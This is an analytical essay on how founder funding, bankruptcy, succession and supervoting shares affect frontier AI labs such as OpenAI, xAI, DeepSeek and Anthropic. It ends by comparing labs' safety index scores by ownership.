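| Musk's gifts to OpenAI | $38 million | 11 hours |
| Pledges to Arena BioWorks, a biology institute | $500 million | 6 days |
| DeepSeek's June 2026 round | $7.4 billion | Under 3 months |
| DeepSeek's autumn 2026 round | $15.9 billion | 6 months |
| SpaceX's flotation | $85.7 billion | 2 years and 9 months |

These figures make labs look closer to ruin than they are, because capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years. A lab can stop building data centres and keep using the ones it has. DeepSeek almost certainly spends far less than SpaceX, and it now has some income. *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) puts its revenue at $400 million a year or more, though $400 million would cover less than five days of SpaceX's spending.

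Musk is unlikely to run out of money. His stake in SpaceX, worth more than $900 billion in August 2026, would on paper cover spending at the same rate for 29 years, though selling that many shares would push the price down. A founder that rich is more likely to stop funding a lab because he changes his mind than because he runs out of money.

### Musk's money and OpenAI

OpenAI has published many of its early emails and notes to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI chose which ones to publish, so they are one side's record, but they include Musk's own messages.

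In late 2015, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless, so he proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) puts Musk's contributions at $38 million.

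Musk's email was an informal message about what to announce, but taken literally, it committed him to more than $850 million that OpenAI never received. American courts sometimes enforce a pledge to a charity, especially if the charity has spent money relying on it, but OpenAI is not known to have tried to enforce this one.

OpenAI depended heavily on Musk at first. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes from November 2017, in which Musk complains that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. By then the lab wanted much more. That July its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had asked for 5,000 specialised chips instead of 600. In an email included in OpenAI (2024), *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he estimated that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would cost less than $10 billion.

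According to OpenAI, everyone agreed that summer that a for-profit company should raise the money, but they disagreed about who would control it. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and in September he registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. He withheld his funding during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs instead.

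Musk's partners rejected his terms because they did not think any one person should have absolute control. In October an intermediary told them that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats, and promise not to leave for a time or poach staff. OpenAI thinks he might have resumed funding if they had accepted.

Musk seems to have used his money to win an argument, but a more sympathetic reading is that he had good reason to stop giving to a charity whose leaders were planning a company. Brockman's notes also contain the line "the true answer is that we want him out." Whatever Musk's motive, the lab had to accept his terms or find another funder.

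OpenAI could find another funder because it was small. It had 55 staff in July 2017, and Brockman thought it would need at most $150 million for 2018, which is less than two days of spending at SpaceX's reported rate. If a frontier lab's only funder stopped paying during a dispute today, hardly anyone could step in as Hoffman did.

Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, then resigned as co-chair in February 2018. That December he told his former partners that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI had replaced its dependence on one donor with dependence on investors, and in November 2023 Microsoft's job offers to OpenAI's staff helped defeat OpenAI's board.

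Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves at a charity's expense. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury of nine took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits* reports that OpenAI had argued for time limits of three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. The jury found that Musk knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed Musk's claims.

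The trial therefore settled very little about what a nonprofit lab owes its donors. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, where cases often take more than a year, and the dismissal stands unless that court reverses it. In the meantime, a donor who dislikes a lab's direction would be wise to object before paying the next instalment, because afterwards he would need a lawyer and have a deadline for suing.

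### Finding someone else to pay

Musk has moved much of the cost of his own lab, xAI, onto other people. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI less than a year later. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both purchases as deals between companies under common control, so SpaceX revised its past accounts to include xAI's results.

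Before the merger, xAI's investors could refuse to provide more money, but SpaceX's shareholders other than Musk cannot. Musk owns nearly half of SpaceX, so the other shareholders bore a little over half of the reported $7.7 billion, or about $4 billion in one quarter.

They also own a little over half of whatever that money bought. Anyone who bought shares at the flotation knew that SpaceX included an AI lab, but people who had invested in a rocket company years earlier had less choice about owning part of one. The merger makes xAI much less likely to run out of money suddenly. It also ends the regular fundraising in which investors could have asked about safety before investing.

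Liang moved DeepSeek from his own money to outside investors' money. His fund, High-Flyer, had paid for the lab from its own balance sheet, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, so a bad year of trading could have cut the lab's budget. An AI entrepreneur quoted in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* said that Liang could not keep subsidising DeepSeek from the fund indefinitely.

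Money was only part of the reason DeepSeek sought outside investment. It was losing researchers, and industry insiders told Yicai Global that outside investment would put a market price on its staff's share options. An employee weighing a rival's offer cannot easily value options in a company whose shares no outsider has ever bought. Yang and colleagues attribute the timing to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that alarmed DeepSeek. Liang seems to have concluded that his own fortune was no longer enough to compete, though none of this suggests that he had run out of money. He raised the investment on terms that left him in control.

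### Promises that ended early

The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows that a lab can lose money it has already received. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange, paid for the FTX Future Fund, which supported work on long-term risks, including those from AI. Fortune (2022) reports that the fund launched in February 2022 with plans to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by September. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

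Grantees had almost no notice. The fund's staff resigned that week and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Another of Bankman-Fried's charities paused its remaining payments to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation. ProPublica's leaders told staff that they would use other money to keep the work going, which a lab with only one patron could not have done.

FTX's lawyers then asked for money back. American law often lets them reclaim gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed, and sometimes earlier ones, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and America, paid back $26.8 million, which according to its *EV updates* was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Smaller recipients may have kept their money. A commenter on *habryka's quick takes*,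 a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that FTX's lawyers had told the court that suing many of them would cost more than it was worth.

Effective Ventures did not foresee FTX's collapse, despite its close ties to the funder. One trustee of its British charity was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another advised the Future Fund. An investigation commissioned by the charities found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) praised the other trustees for setting the FTX money aside quickly, but found that the two men's double roles made it unclear whom they were acting for.

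FTX had also put about $500 million into Anthropic. Anthropic kept the money because it had given FTX shares in return, which FTX's lawyers sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. A charity gives its donor nothing that creditors can sell. An investor-backed lab is therefore less likely than a nonprofit to have to return a bankrupt funder's money, though it may end up with shareholders it did not choose.

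Paul Allen was getting richer when he changed his mind about Interval Research, the Silicon Valley computer laboratory he founded in 1992. According to Tech Monitor, he had promised ten years of funding for 100 researchers. By 1999 the laboratory had about 70. Allen had become interested in cable television and redirected the laboratory towards it, and its director stepped down. *A Silicon Valley Laboratory Shuts Down* (Markoff, 2000) reported that on 21 April 2000 a press release replaced Interval's website and announced that Allen had closed the laboratory.

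Allen could easily have paid for the last two years. Interval cost him about $100 million in all, and by Tech Monitor's figures he had recently bought cable companies for about $14 billion. His investment chief said in CIOL's *Allen shuts down research firm* that it no longer made sense to fund research with a long lead time.

The staff had some warning, since the laboratory had changed direction the year before. About 30 could move to Allen's new broadband company. Markoff counted 50 remaining employees and CIOL counted 120, so roughly 20 to 90 people lost their jobs.

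When Interval closed, Allen kept its results. The lab was so secretive that Salon's *Money for nothing* (2000) offers only guesses about most of what it produced, and Techdirt's *The Story Behind Interval* mentions gag orders in the severance packages. Interval's patents went to Allen's licensing company, which sued 11 firms in 2010, including Apple and Google, according to E-Commerce Times. Part of the case was revived on appeal, but the company lost for good in 2018. A founder who closed an AI lab this way could keep its models and safety research, and pay the people who understood them not to discuss them.

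Having five billionaire backers instead of one did not save Arena BioWorks. It opened near Boston in January 2024 with $500 million in pledges, and aimed to free scientists from applying for grants. In August 2025 it laid off 22 people, about 30% of its staff, according to Fierce Biotech's *Arena BioWorks, 19 months after splashy launch, lays off 30%*. It announced a new chief executive in September and its closure on 4 November.

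Arena BioWorks's investors voted unanimously to close the institute and blamed conditions in the biotechnology industry. Fierce Biotech's *Billionaire-backed Arena BioWorks shutters less than 2 years after launch* reports that about 50 people lost their jobs and received severance pay that the institute called generous. Its scientists planned to continue work on the most promising medicines. *Bell Labs Wasn't Built in a Day. Or Two Years* (2025), a blog post about the closure, says that Arena had spent only about $100 million of its "committed" $500 million. The rest would have lasted another seven or eight years at the same rate, but it still belonged to the investors. Having several funders protects a lab only if some would stay when the others left, but Arena's five backers all faced the same market and decided together.

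### What an insolvent lab owes

No frontier lab has yet gone through a public bankruptcy. Labs that struggle to raise money have tended to make a deal with a bigger company before reaching that point. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a well-funded AI start-up, including two of its founders, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models.

If a lab went bankrupt in the United States, its most valuable asset might be its models' weights. A lender who had taken the weights as security would have the first claim on the proceeds from their sale. Otherwise, a trustee or the lab's managers would sell them for the benefit of all the creditors, which generally means taking the best offer. The government could block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but no rule requires a domestic buyer to be careful with the weights.

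Most of the lab's safety promises would not bind that buyer. A company that buys another's assets usually does not take on the seller's debts or contracts, and the lab's safety framework and charter bind only the lab. If the lab had signed a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to halt releases, it could abandon that contract in bankruptcy, and the supervisor would be left with a claim for money.

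Statutes are more durable, but California's SB 53 applies to developers who train frontier models, so it might not cover a buyer who only runs a failed lab's model, at least until the buyer starts training it further. The failed lab may also have had too little revenue to fall under the law's rules for large developers.

The best precedent is the bankruptcy of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company that filed in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. Federal bankruptcy law has special rules for selling customers' personal information, so the court appointed an ombudsman to examine the sale, and more than two dozen states went to court over it. The winning bidder offered $305 million and promised to keep the company's privacy policies. Congress could create a similar review for dangerous models, in which an expert could recommend conditions or ask the court to have the weights destroyed.

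The winning bidder was a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive. An AI founder with private wealth could likewise let his lab fail, then buy back its models without taking on its debts or most of its promises.

A nonprofit lab's creditors would also be paid first, but a sale would have to follow state charity law, which lets the state's attorney general object. DeepSeek's creditors would gain little from the weights it has published, since anyone can download them.

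The most dangerous period may come before any sale. A lab that is running out of money still has to guard its weights against theft, watch its AI agents and respond to incidents. None of this brings in revenue, and the people who do it can find other jobs.

### Endowments and annual gifts

A founder can remove the threat of withdrawing funding by giving a lab an irrevocable endowment, which the lab invests and draws on to cover its costs. But the endowment has to be large, about 20 times the lab's annual budget, because it can usually pay out only about 5% of its value a year without shrinking much.

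An endowment is affordable for a small lab. EleutherAI, whose annual budget is under $3 million, would need about $60 million. A lab that spent as much as SpaceX reportedly did on AI projects in early 2026 would need about $616 billion, or two-thirds of Musk's stake at its August value. Hardly anyone could endow an entire frontier lab, though a founder could endow its safety testing.

The endowment's assets matter too. According to OpenAI, its Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in January 2026. No donor can take that stake away, but the Foundation loses money if it blocks a profitable model. A lab endowed with its founder's shares in another company would have a similar problem, because its directors would be reluctant to embarrass him until they had sold those shares. An irrevocable gift is also not entirely safe if the donor goes bankrupt soon afterwards, as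 FTX's grantees discovered.

One real advantage of annual gifts is that the donor can stop them. If a nonprofit lab's directors became reckless, a worried donor might be the only person with any leverage over them. An endowment would make the directors independent of the donor without making them answer to anyone else, so it is a better remedy for a lab whose directors face some other check, such as an attorney general who pays attention to the lab.

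A founder could, more cheaply, place two or three years' spending with an independent trustee and promise the same period of notice before he stopped paying. Interval's researchers had a ten-year promise with no money set aside for it, and a smaller sum held by a trustee would have served them better. This arrangement would also weaken any threat to withdraw, because the lab would have time to look for other funders.

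A frontier lab also needs money to close safely. American nuclear plant operators must show they will have the funds to dismantle their reactors, so that a bankrupt owner does not leave the public with the bill. A lab could set aside enough to secure its weights, shut down its agents and keep a few security and safety staff for a year after everyone else leaves. That would cost a tiny fraction of an endowment, and a government could require it of every frontier lab, whoever owns it.

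## What happens when the founder dies or leaves

Money held by an independent trustee could keep a lab running after its founder dies. The founder's powers besides funding pass to several people, though nobody inherits some of them.

When the founder dies, his shares go into his estate. An executor manages them, and usually votes them, until his heirs receive them, which can take years. Shares he had already put in a trust stay there, and the trust's documents, which are usually private, determine who votes them. His board seat and his job as chief executive become vacant. His heirs don't inherit either position, but they can take both if they have enough votes. A personal right to appoint directors ends at his death unless the document that created it names a successor.

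Unpaid pledges are less secure. A living founder can honour a pledge that no court would enforce, but an executor has a duty to the heirs and may have to refuse to pay it unless it is legally binding or repeated in the will. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, and any who die before doing so will need to have included the promise in their wills.

A founder's heirs don't inherit his personal authority. OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman in 2023 although he had no votes, and they would not have done the same for his heirs. SpaceX warned investors that losing Musk could disrupt its management and damage its relationships with customers. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* reports that the company has no key person insurance on him. An heir with all of Musk's votes would still have to win over engineers who had come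 to work for Musk, so staff would have more leverage over the heir than they have over Musk, at least at first.

A founder who resigns usually gives up less control than one who dies, because he keeps his shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin left their executive jobs at Alphabet in December 2019 but kept their joint majority of the votes. Brin returned to work on AI models in 2023. A founder in this position can overrule the people running the lab without having to answer for its daily decisions.

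### Shares that keep their extra votes

When the founder dies, supervoting shares become ordinary shares at some companies and pass to the heirs with all their votes at others. At Meta, Zuckerberg's heirs would control the company with about 61% of the votes if his shares kept their ten votes each, but would have about 13.5% if the shares became ordinary ones.

| Lab | If the founder dies | If the founder resigns and keeps his shares |
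|---|---|---|
| xAI, inside SpaceX | Ten-vote shares can pass intact to family, trusts and some charities | Musk keeps his votes |
| Meta | Ten-vote shares can pass to Zuckerberg's descendants | Zuckerberg keeps his votes |
| DeepSeek | No published plan | Liang keeps the votes attached to his own shares |
| Google DeepMind | The dead founder's ten-vote shares become ordinary, after a delay of up to nine months | Page and Brin have kept theirs |
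| Anthropic | The founder leaves the company that casts the founders' vote; a successor may take the place | The same |
| OpenAI | Altman has no controlling votes to pass on | The same |

Under a rule Google set when it went public in 2004, either founder can leave voting control to the other when he dies, but only for nine months. After that, the survivor would have the largest block of votes but not a majority.

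Facebook, as Meta was then called, told investors in 2012 that Zuckerberg's shares would go to whichever people or organisations he had designated. In 2016 it explained that he could resign and keep control, and might pass it to his descendants. The company proposed to convert his ten-vote shares once he no longer led it, as part of a plan to issue new shares without votes. Shareholders sued over the non-voting shares, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, including the part that would have limited his control. Meta's annual report for 2023 added a warning that Zuckerberg takes part in combat sports, extreme sports and recreational aviation, which carry a risk of death.

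A Class B share in SpaceX normally loses its extra votes when it is transferred. The company's June prospectus makes exceptions for transfers to family members and to certain trusts and non-profits, and for some transfers made for "estate or succession planning purposes". It doesn't mention shares losing their extra votes when the holder dies. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore expect control to pass to Musk's heirs or to the managers of his trusts. The prospectus doesn't identify the heirs or the managers.

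Taxes probably wouldn't end the family's control. The federal estate tax takes 40% of a very large fortune, apart from what goes to a spouse or charity. On a stake worth $900 billion, that could be $360 billion. If the heirs sold two-fifths of the shares to pay it, they would still have roughly 70% of the votes, provided that they voted together. With more than a dozen children, Musk's heirs might not all vote the same way.

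Conversion could also let people with a small stake choose most of SpaceX's directors. If Musk left all his Class B shares to a friend who did not qualify for an exception, those shares would become ordinary, but the remaining Class B holders would still elect 51% of the board. Those holders owned less than 4% of the company on the June figures. The Council of Institutional Investors, or CII (2026), objected to the underlying rule in a letter to SpaceX that month.

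DeepSeek has published nothing about succession. Under Chinese company law, the heirs of a shareholder in a limited liability company take his place unless its articles provide otherwise. Liang reportedly casts the votes of most of the June investors because he manages the partnership that holds their shares. His heirs might not inherit that role automatically. If he holds it personally, Chinese law lets them take it over only if the partnership agreement provides for it or all the partners consent. Investors who have no say over Liang could therefore help decide who replaces him as manager.

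### Successors at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders cast 50.1% of the vote through a company called Founder LLC. A founder loses their place in it if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause by the others. Lichtenberg reports that the special vote ends once the company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

The founders may be able to extend their control beyond that limit. Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026) reports that each founder can name successors, ranked in order of preference, and keep the names confidential. An early copy of the filing counted these successors towards the minimum of three, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. If the final terms do the same, successors whose names have never been made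 public could hold the founders' majority after all seven founders have died or left.

If the special vote did end, public shareholders would elect the directors that the trust does not choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers. Shareholders would therefore need years to replace all the directors they elect. The trust would still choose most of the board, and its special share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. As loops notes, the agreement that governs the trust is not public.

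Even so, Anthropic is better prepared for one founder's death than SpaceX, Meta or DeepSeek. Six other founders who already know the company would remain, and the trust could keep the board working.

### A founder who can no longer decide

A founder's incapacity may be harder to deal with than death, because people can disagree about whether it has happened. Sumner Redstone, who built a media empire out of his father's cinema chain, controlled about 80% of the votes in both Viacom and CBS. A trust was to take over his shares if he died or became incapacitated. In May 2016, when he was 92, he removed Viacom's chief executive, Philippe Dauman, as one of its trustees. Dauman sued, claiming that Redstone no longer understood what he was doing and that his daughter Shari was manipulating him. Redstone's lawyers denied it. The two sides settled that August and Dauman left Viacom, so no court decided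 whether Redstone had been competent to vote his shares.

If Musk were too ill to make decisions, other executives could run SpaceX from day to day, but its directors could not replace him without the consent of whoever had the legal right to vote his shares. His family and colleagues might spend months in court over who had that right, while xAI kept training models.

### The Howard Hughes Medical Institute

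Musk could also leave his votes to a charity, since SpaceX lets some non-profits hold Class B shares. Howard Hughes, the aviator and industrialist, did something similar during his lifetime. In December 1953 he created a medical research institute in Delaware and gave it all the shares of Hughes Aircraft, a large military contractor. He made himself the institute's only trustee, so he controlled the charity and, through it, the company. The institute supported some good scientists, but for two decades it spent very little relative to the value of the company it owned, and critics called it a tax shelter.

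Hughes died on 5 April 1976 without having named another trustee. Nobody found a valid will. The institute argued that he had left it his remaining fortune in a lost will. It could not produce the two witnesses that Nevada law required, and the state's supreme court rejected the claim in 1980. His relatives inherited the money.

Howard Hughes's heirs did not inherit Hughes Aircraft, because it already belonged to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Two of Hughes's close associates, the executive Frank William Gay and the lawyer Chester Davis, kept running the institute. Delaware's attorney general and Hughes's cousin William Lummis, who was managing the estate, challenged their control. Hughes had been the sole trustee and had left no instructions for replacing him, so Delaware's Court of Chancery had to decide how to do so.

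In 1984, eight years after Howard Hughes's death, the court appointed eight trustees for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. They included Gay and Lummis, who had been on opposite sides. Among the others were Hanna Gray, president of the University of Chicago; Irving Shapiro, a former head of the chemical company DuPont; and Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, who became the institute's president.

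The new trustees sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors in 1985 for about $5.2 billion in cash and shares. In 1987 they settled a long dispute with the tax authorities by paying $35 million and promising to spend an extra $500 million over ten years. The institute became one of the world's largest private funders of biomedical research, and its endowment now exceeds $20 billion.

Hughes's death freed the institute from his neglect only because he had not arranged for a successor. If he had named Gay as the next trustee, the court would have had much less reason to intervene. If he had kept the Hughes Aircraft shares himself, his relatives would have inherited a military contractor. The attorney general also had the right to go to court because the institute was a charity, and no official would have that right over the inheritance of xAI.

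Such a long dispute would be much more dangerous at a frontier lab. An eight-year wait for proper trustees was tolerable in medical research, but AI labs now release several generations of models in that time. Meanwhile, people with a doubtful right to make the lab's decisions would be making them, as Gay and Davis did.

### The Allen Institute for AI

When Paul Allen died in October 2018, the Allen Institute for AI had a board but depended on his money. That February, he had committed $125 million to it over three years. Three years' funding protects a lab much less than an endowment does, though accounts of the institute sometimes call the sum an endowment.

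After Paul Allen died, his sister Jody became executor of his estate and trustee of his trust. The estate continued to support the Allen Institute for AI, and Oren Etzioni, whom Allen had chosen to lead it, stayed until 2022. Other projects did worse. The estate sold Allen's rocket-launch company, Stratolaunch, in 2019. His computer museum in Seattle closed during the pandemic and never reopened, and the estate auctioned many of its exhibits in 2024.

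The institute's work changed gradually. In 2021 it took over conservation projects from Allen's company Vulcan, including software that helps rangers protect wildlife and a system for spotting illegal fishing. Peter Clark, one of its longest-serving researchers, led it for a while after Etzioni left. Ali Farhadi became chief executive in 2023 and made open language models central to its research. The institute released the first, OLMo, in February 2024, along with its training data and code, which most labs keep secret.

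The institute changed more when it got a new funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, which the estate launched in 2025 with $3.1 billion. Farhadi and several senior researchers left in 2026, partly because of the Fund's new priorities. Microsoft hired some of the institute's best-known people.

Nobody can know whether Allen would have approved. He wanted AI to serve the common good, and both open models and wildlife protection fit that goal. He might also have ended the funding himself, as he did at Interval. The estate supported the institute's researchers for several more years. But they had joined a lab whose patron was fascinated by their subject, and they eventually had to justify their work to people who had other priorities and the same power to end the funding.

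### Studies of what a founder's death does

Young companies depend heavily on their founders. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide's *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013) examined the deaths of more than 500 Norwegian entrepreneurs, comparing their companies with similar ones whose founders were still alive. Deaths are more informative than resignations, because founders often leave when a business is already in trouble. On average, a founder's death reduced sales by about 60% and employment by about 17%, and the companies did not recover in the following years. The damage was greater when the founder was highly educated.

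Most of those companies were tiny, and a founder who was also the main salesman would be hard to replace. SpaceX has thousands of staff and experienced managers. DeepSeek may be more like the small companies, because Liang helps direct the research and has set its priorities from the start.

*An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (1985), by Bruce Johnson and colleagues, found that share prices at listed American companies tended to rise after the sudden death of a senior executive who was a founder, and fall after the death of one who was not. One explanation is that some founders had stayed too long and nobody could remove them. A death also makes a takeover easier, which would raise the share price even if the founder had been managing well.

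Appointing a relative as chief executive tends to hurt a firm's performance. *Inside the Family Firm* (2007), by Morten Bennedsen and colleagues, examined more than 5,000 changes of chief executive in Denmark. A simple comparison would mislead, because families may keep the job when business is good and hire outsiders when it is bad, or the reverse. The researchers therefore used the sex of the departing executive's first child, since families were more likely to keep the job if that child was a boy, and a baby's sex has nothing to do with the firm's prospects. Appointing a relative reduced the firm's return on assets by at least four percentage points.

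Musk's heirs could avoid this harm by hiring a professional to run SpaceX. They would then be supervising a manager, which is the role that Sonnenfeld and Tian defend, but they might not know enough about AI to do it well.

A founder's death may also free researchers to try other ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, their collaborators published less in those fields, while outsiders published about 8% more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become influential. A controlling founder might suppress more ideas than these scientists did, because few of them owned the laboratories where others in their field worked. But the founder's heirs could suppress the same ideas if they kept his votes and shared his opinions.

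All four studies measured sales, share prices, profits or publications, so they can't show whether labs become more careful after a founder dies. A lab could become less careful if a cautious founder's heirs want the dividends he gave up, or more careful if a reckless founder's heirs fear the liabilities.

### Choosing who comes next

Supervoting shares are harder to justify for an heir than for a founder. Investors and staff who joined xAI knew they were betting on Musk's judgement, and his record gave them some reason to do so. They have no such reason to rely on an unknown relative or trust manager. The usual argument for founder control is that an exceptional person needs freedom to pursue a long-term vision, but this does not justify giving the same control to whoever that person leaves his shares to.

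Converting the shares at death would avoid this but give power to investors, whom a founder may trust even less. He could instead leave his votes to independent trustees, publish their names, and let them work alongside him for a few years first. He could then no longer quietly change his mind about who should succeed him. The trustees would also need someone to check them, or they would become another group that nobody could remove.

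American regulators already review some transfers of control after an owner's death. SpaceX holds radio licences for its satellites, so anyone who took control of the company after Musk's death would need the consent of the Federal Communications Commission. The commission could ask who they were and whether their control would serve the public interest. No American regulator has a similar duty to review who inherits control of an AI lab. Congress could create one. To keep the lab from spending years under people whose authority was in dispute, Congress could also set a deadline for the decision and provide for an interim manager with the power to halt training and releases.

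## Whether safety practice differs by ownership

A regulator deciding who may inherit a lab would want to know whether founder-controlled labs are less careful than others. Founder-controlled labs do worse on average on the best available safety scores, but there are only three such labs, and other explanations fit the scores at least as well as founder control does. Research on industrial pollution covers far more companies, and its findings on ownership are mixed.

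### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before release. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey it sent to the companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0, and a company's overall score is the average of its domain scores.

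| Company | Founder-controlled? | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance grade | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 2.66 | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Only if two founders agree | 2.01 | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
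| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Meta, xAI and DeepSeek average about 0.8, and the other six about 1.5. That is roughly the difference between a D- and a D+.

The three founder-controlled labs could easily score this low by chance. Of the 84 ways to pick three companies from the nine, 13 give an average at least as low, so if ownership had nothing to do with safety, these labs would still score this low or lower about 15% of the time.

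The gap also depends on how one classifies Google DeepMind, because Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes only jointly. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Larry Page with 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin with 25.3%, a total of 52.7%. Alphabet had issued more shares by mid-July, but the share counts in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) imply that the two founders still had about 52.6%, provided neither had sold. If Google DeepMind is counted in the founder-controlled group, the averages become 1.1 and 1.4. Nearly a third of all possible groups of four would do as badly.

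Mistral, a French company that relies on outside investors, has the lowest score. Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud average 0.7, slightly less than the three founder-controlled labs. The gap between the founder-controlled labs and the others therefore comes entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which average 2.3.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-ranked companies in the index, are also the only ones in it where a trust or charity can choose most of the directors. This arrangement may make a lab more careful, but it is at least as likely that people who worried about safety from the start both set up the arrangement and hired the safety researchers. If so, the same people might have run an equally careful lab with ordinary shares.

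### Other explanations for the gap

The gap appears within both countries, so differences between them do not explain it. Among the American companies, Meta and xAI average 1.0 and the other three 2.3. Among the Chinese ones, DeepSeek scores 0.5 and the other two 0.9. The institute warns against comparing Chinese companies directly with American ones, however. Chinese law already requires security assessments before some AI services launch, so companies there may see less reason to publish voluntary promises, which the index rewards.

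Company age fits the scores better than ownership does. The three lowest-scoring companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, and a young company has had less time to build a safety team or write policies. But age doesn't fully explain the scores, since Anthropic is only two years older and scored highest.

A lab's size probably matters too. The institute counted technical safety papers since 2023 and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 9 from Meta. It found none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. A lab with hundreds of researchers can spare some to write safety papers, though Meta has plenty of researchers and published few.

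The companies' scores divide more clearly by disclosure than by age. The five that answered the survey took the top five places and averaged 1.8, while the four that did not averaged 0.6. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and it gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that does not disclose good ones. A founder who does not answer the survey is certainly less accountable, but his company's models may be no more dangerous.

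The index also grades company structure, so comparing its scores by ownership is partly circular. One indicator is whether a company's legal form includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. But leaving out the entire governance domain keeps the gap about the same, at between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

Founder control might make a lab's conduct more changeable without making it consistently worse, because one person can change a policy alone. The Future of Life Institute published the previous edition in December 2025. Between the two editions, Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek's from 1.02 to 0.47. These three scores moved by an average of 0.43 points, compared with 0.09 for the five other companies in both editions.

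Half a year of data on three companies is limited evidence for that conclusion. xAI answered the 2025 survey but not the 2026 one, so part of its fall may reflect the missing response. The institute had also added an indicator on how companies handle serious incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI for the sexualised images that Grok produced.

Some failures were common to all nine companies, regardless of who owned them. None earned better than a D+ for its plans to control AI more capable than people. None had tested the models under review in a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something harmful.

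### Scores for written frameworks

The gap disappears on a narrower measure. Stelling and colleagues scored only what twelve companies had promised in their safety frameworks.

| Company | Overall framework score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
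| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The two founder-controlled companies, Meta and xAI, average 18.5% in the nonprofit SaferAI's scoring of company frameworks, and the other ten average 19.2%. Counting Google DeepMind as founder-controlled changes the averages to 19.0% and 19.1%. Some companies may be in the wrong group, because start-ups such as Magic and Cohere do not publish full details of their founders' voting rights. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework. Without G42, the other nine companies average 18.7%, so the result barely changes.

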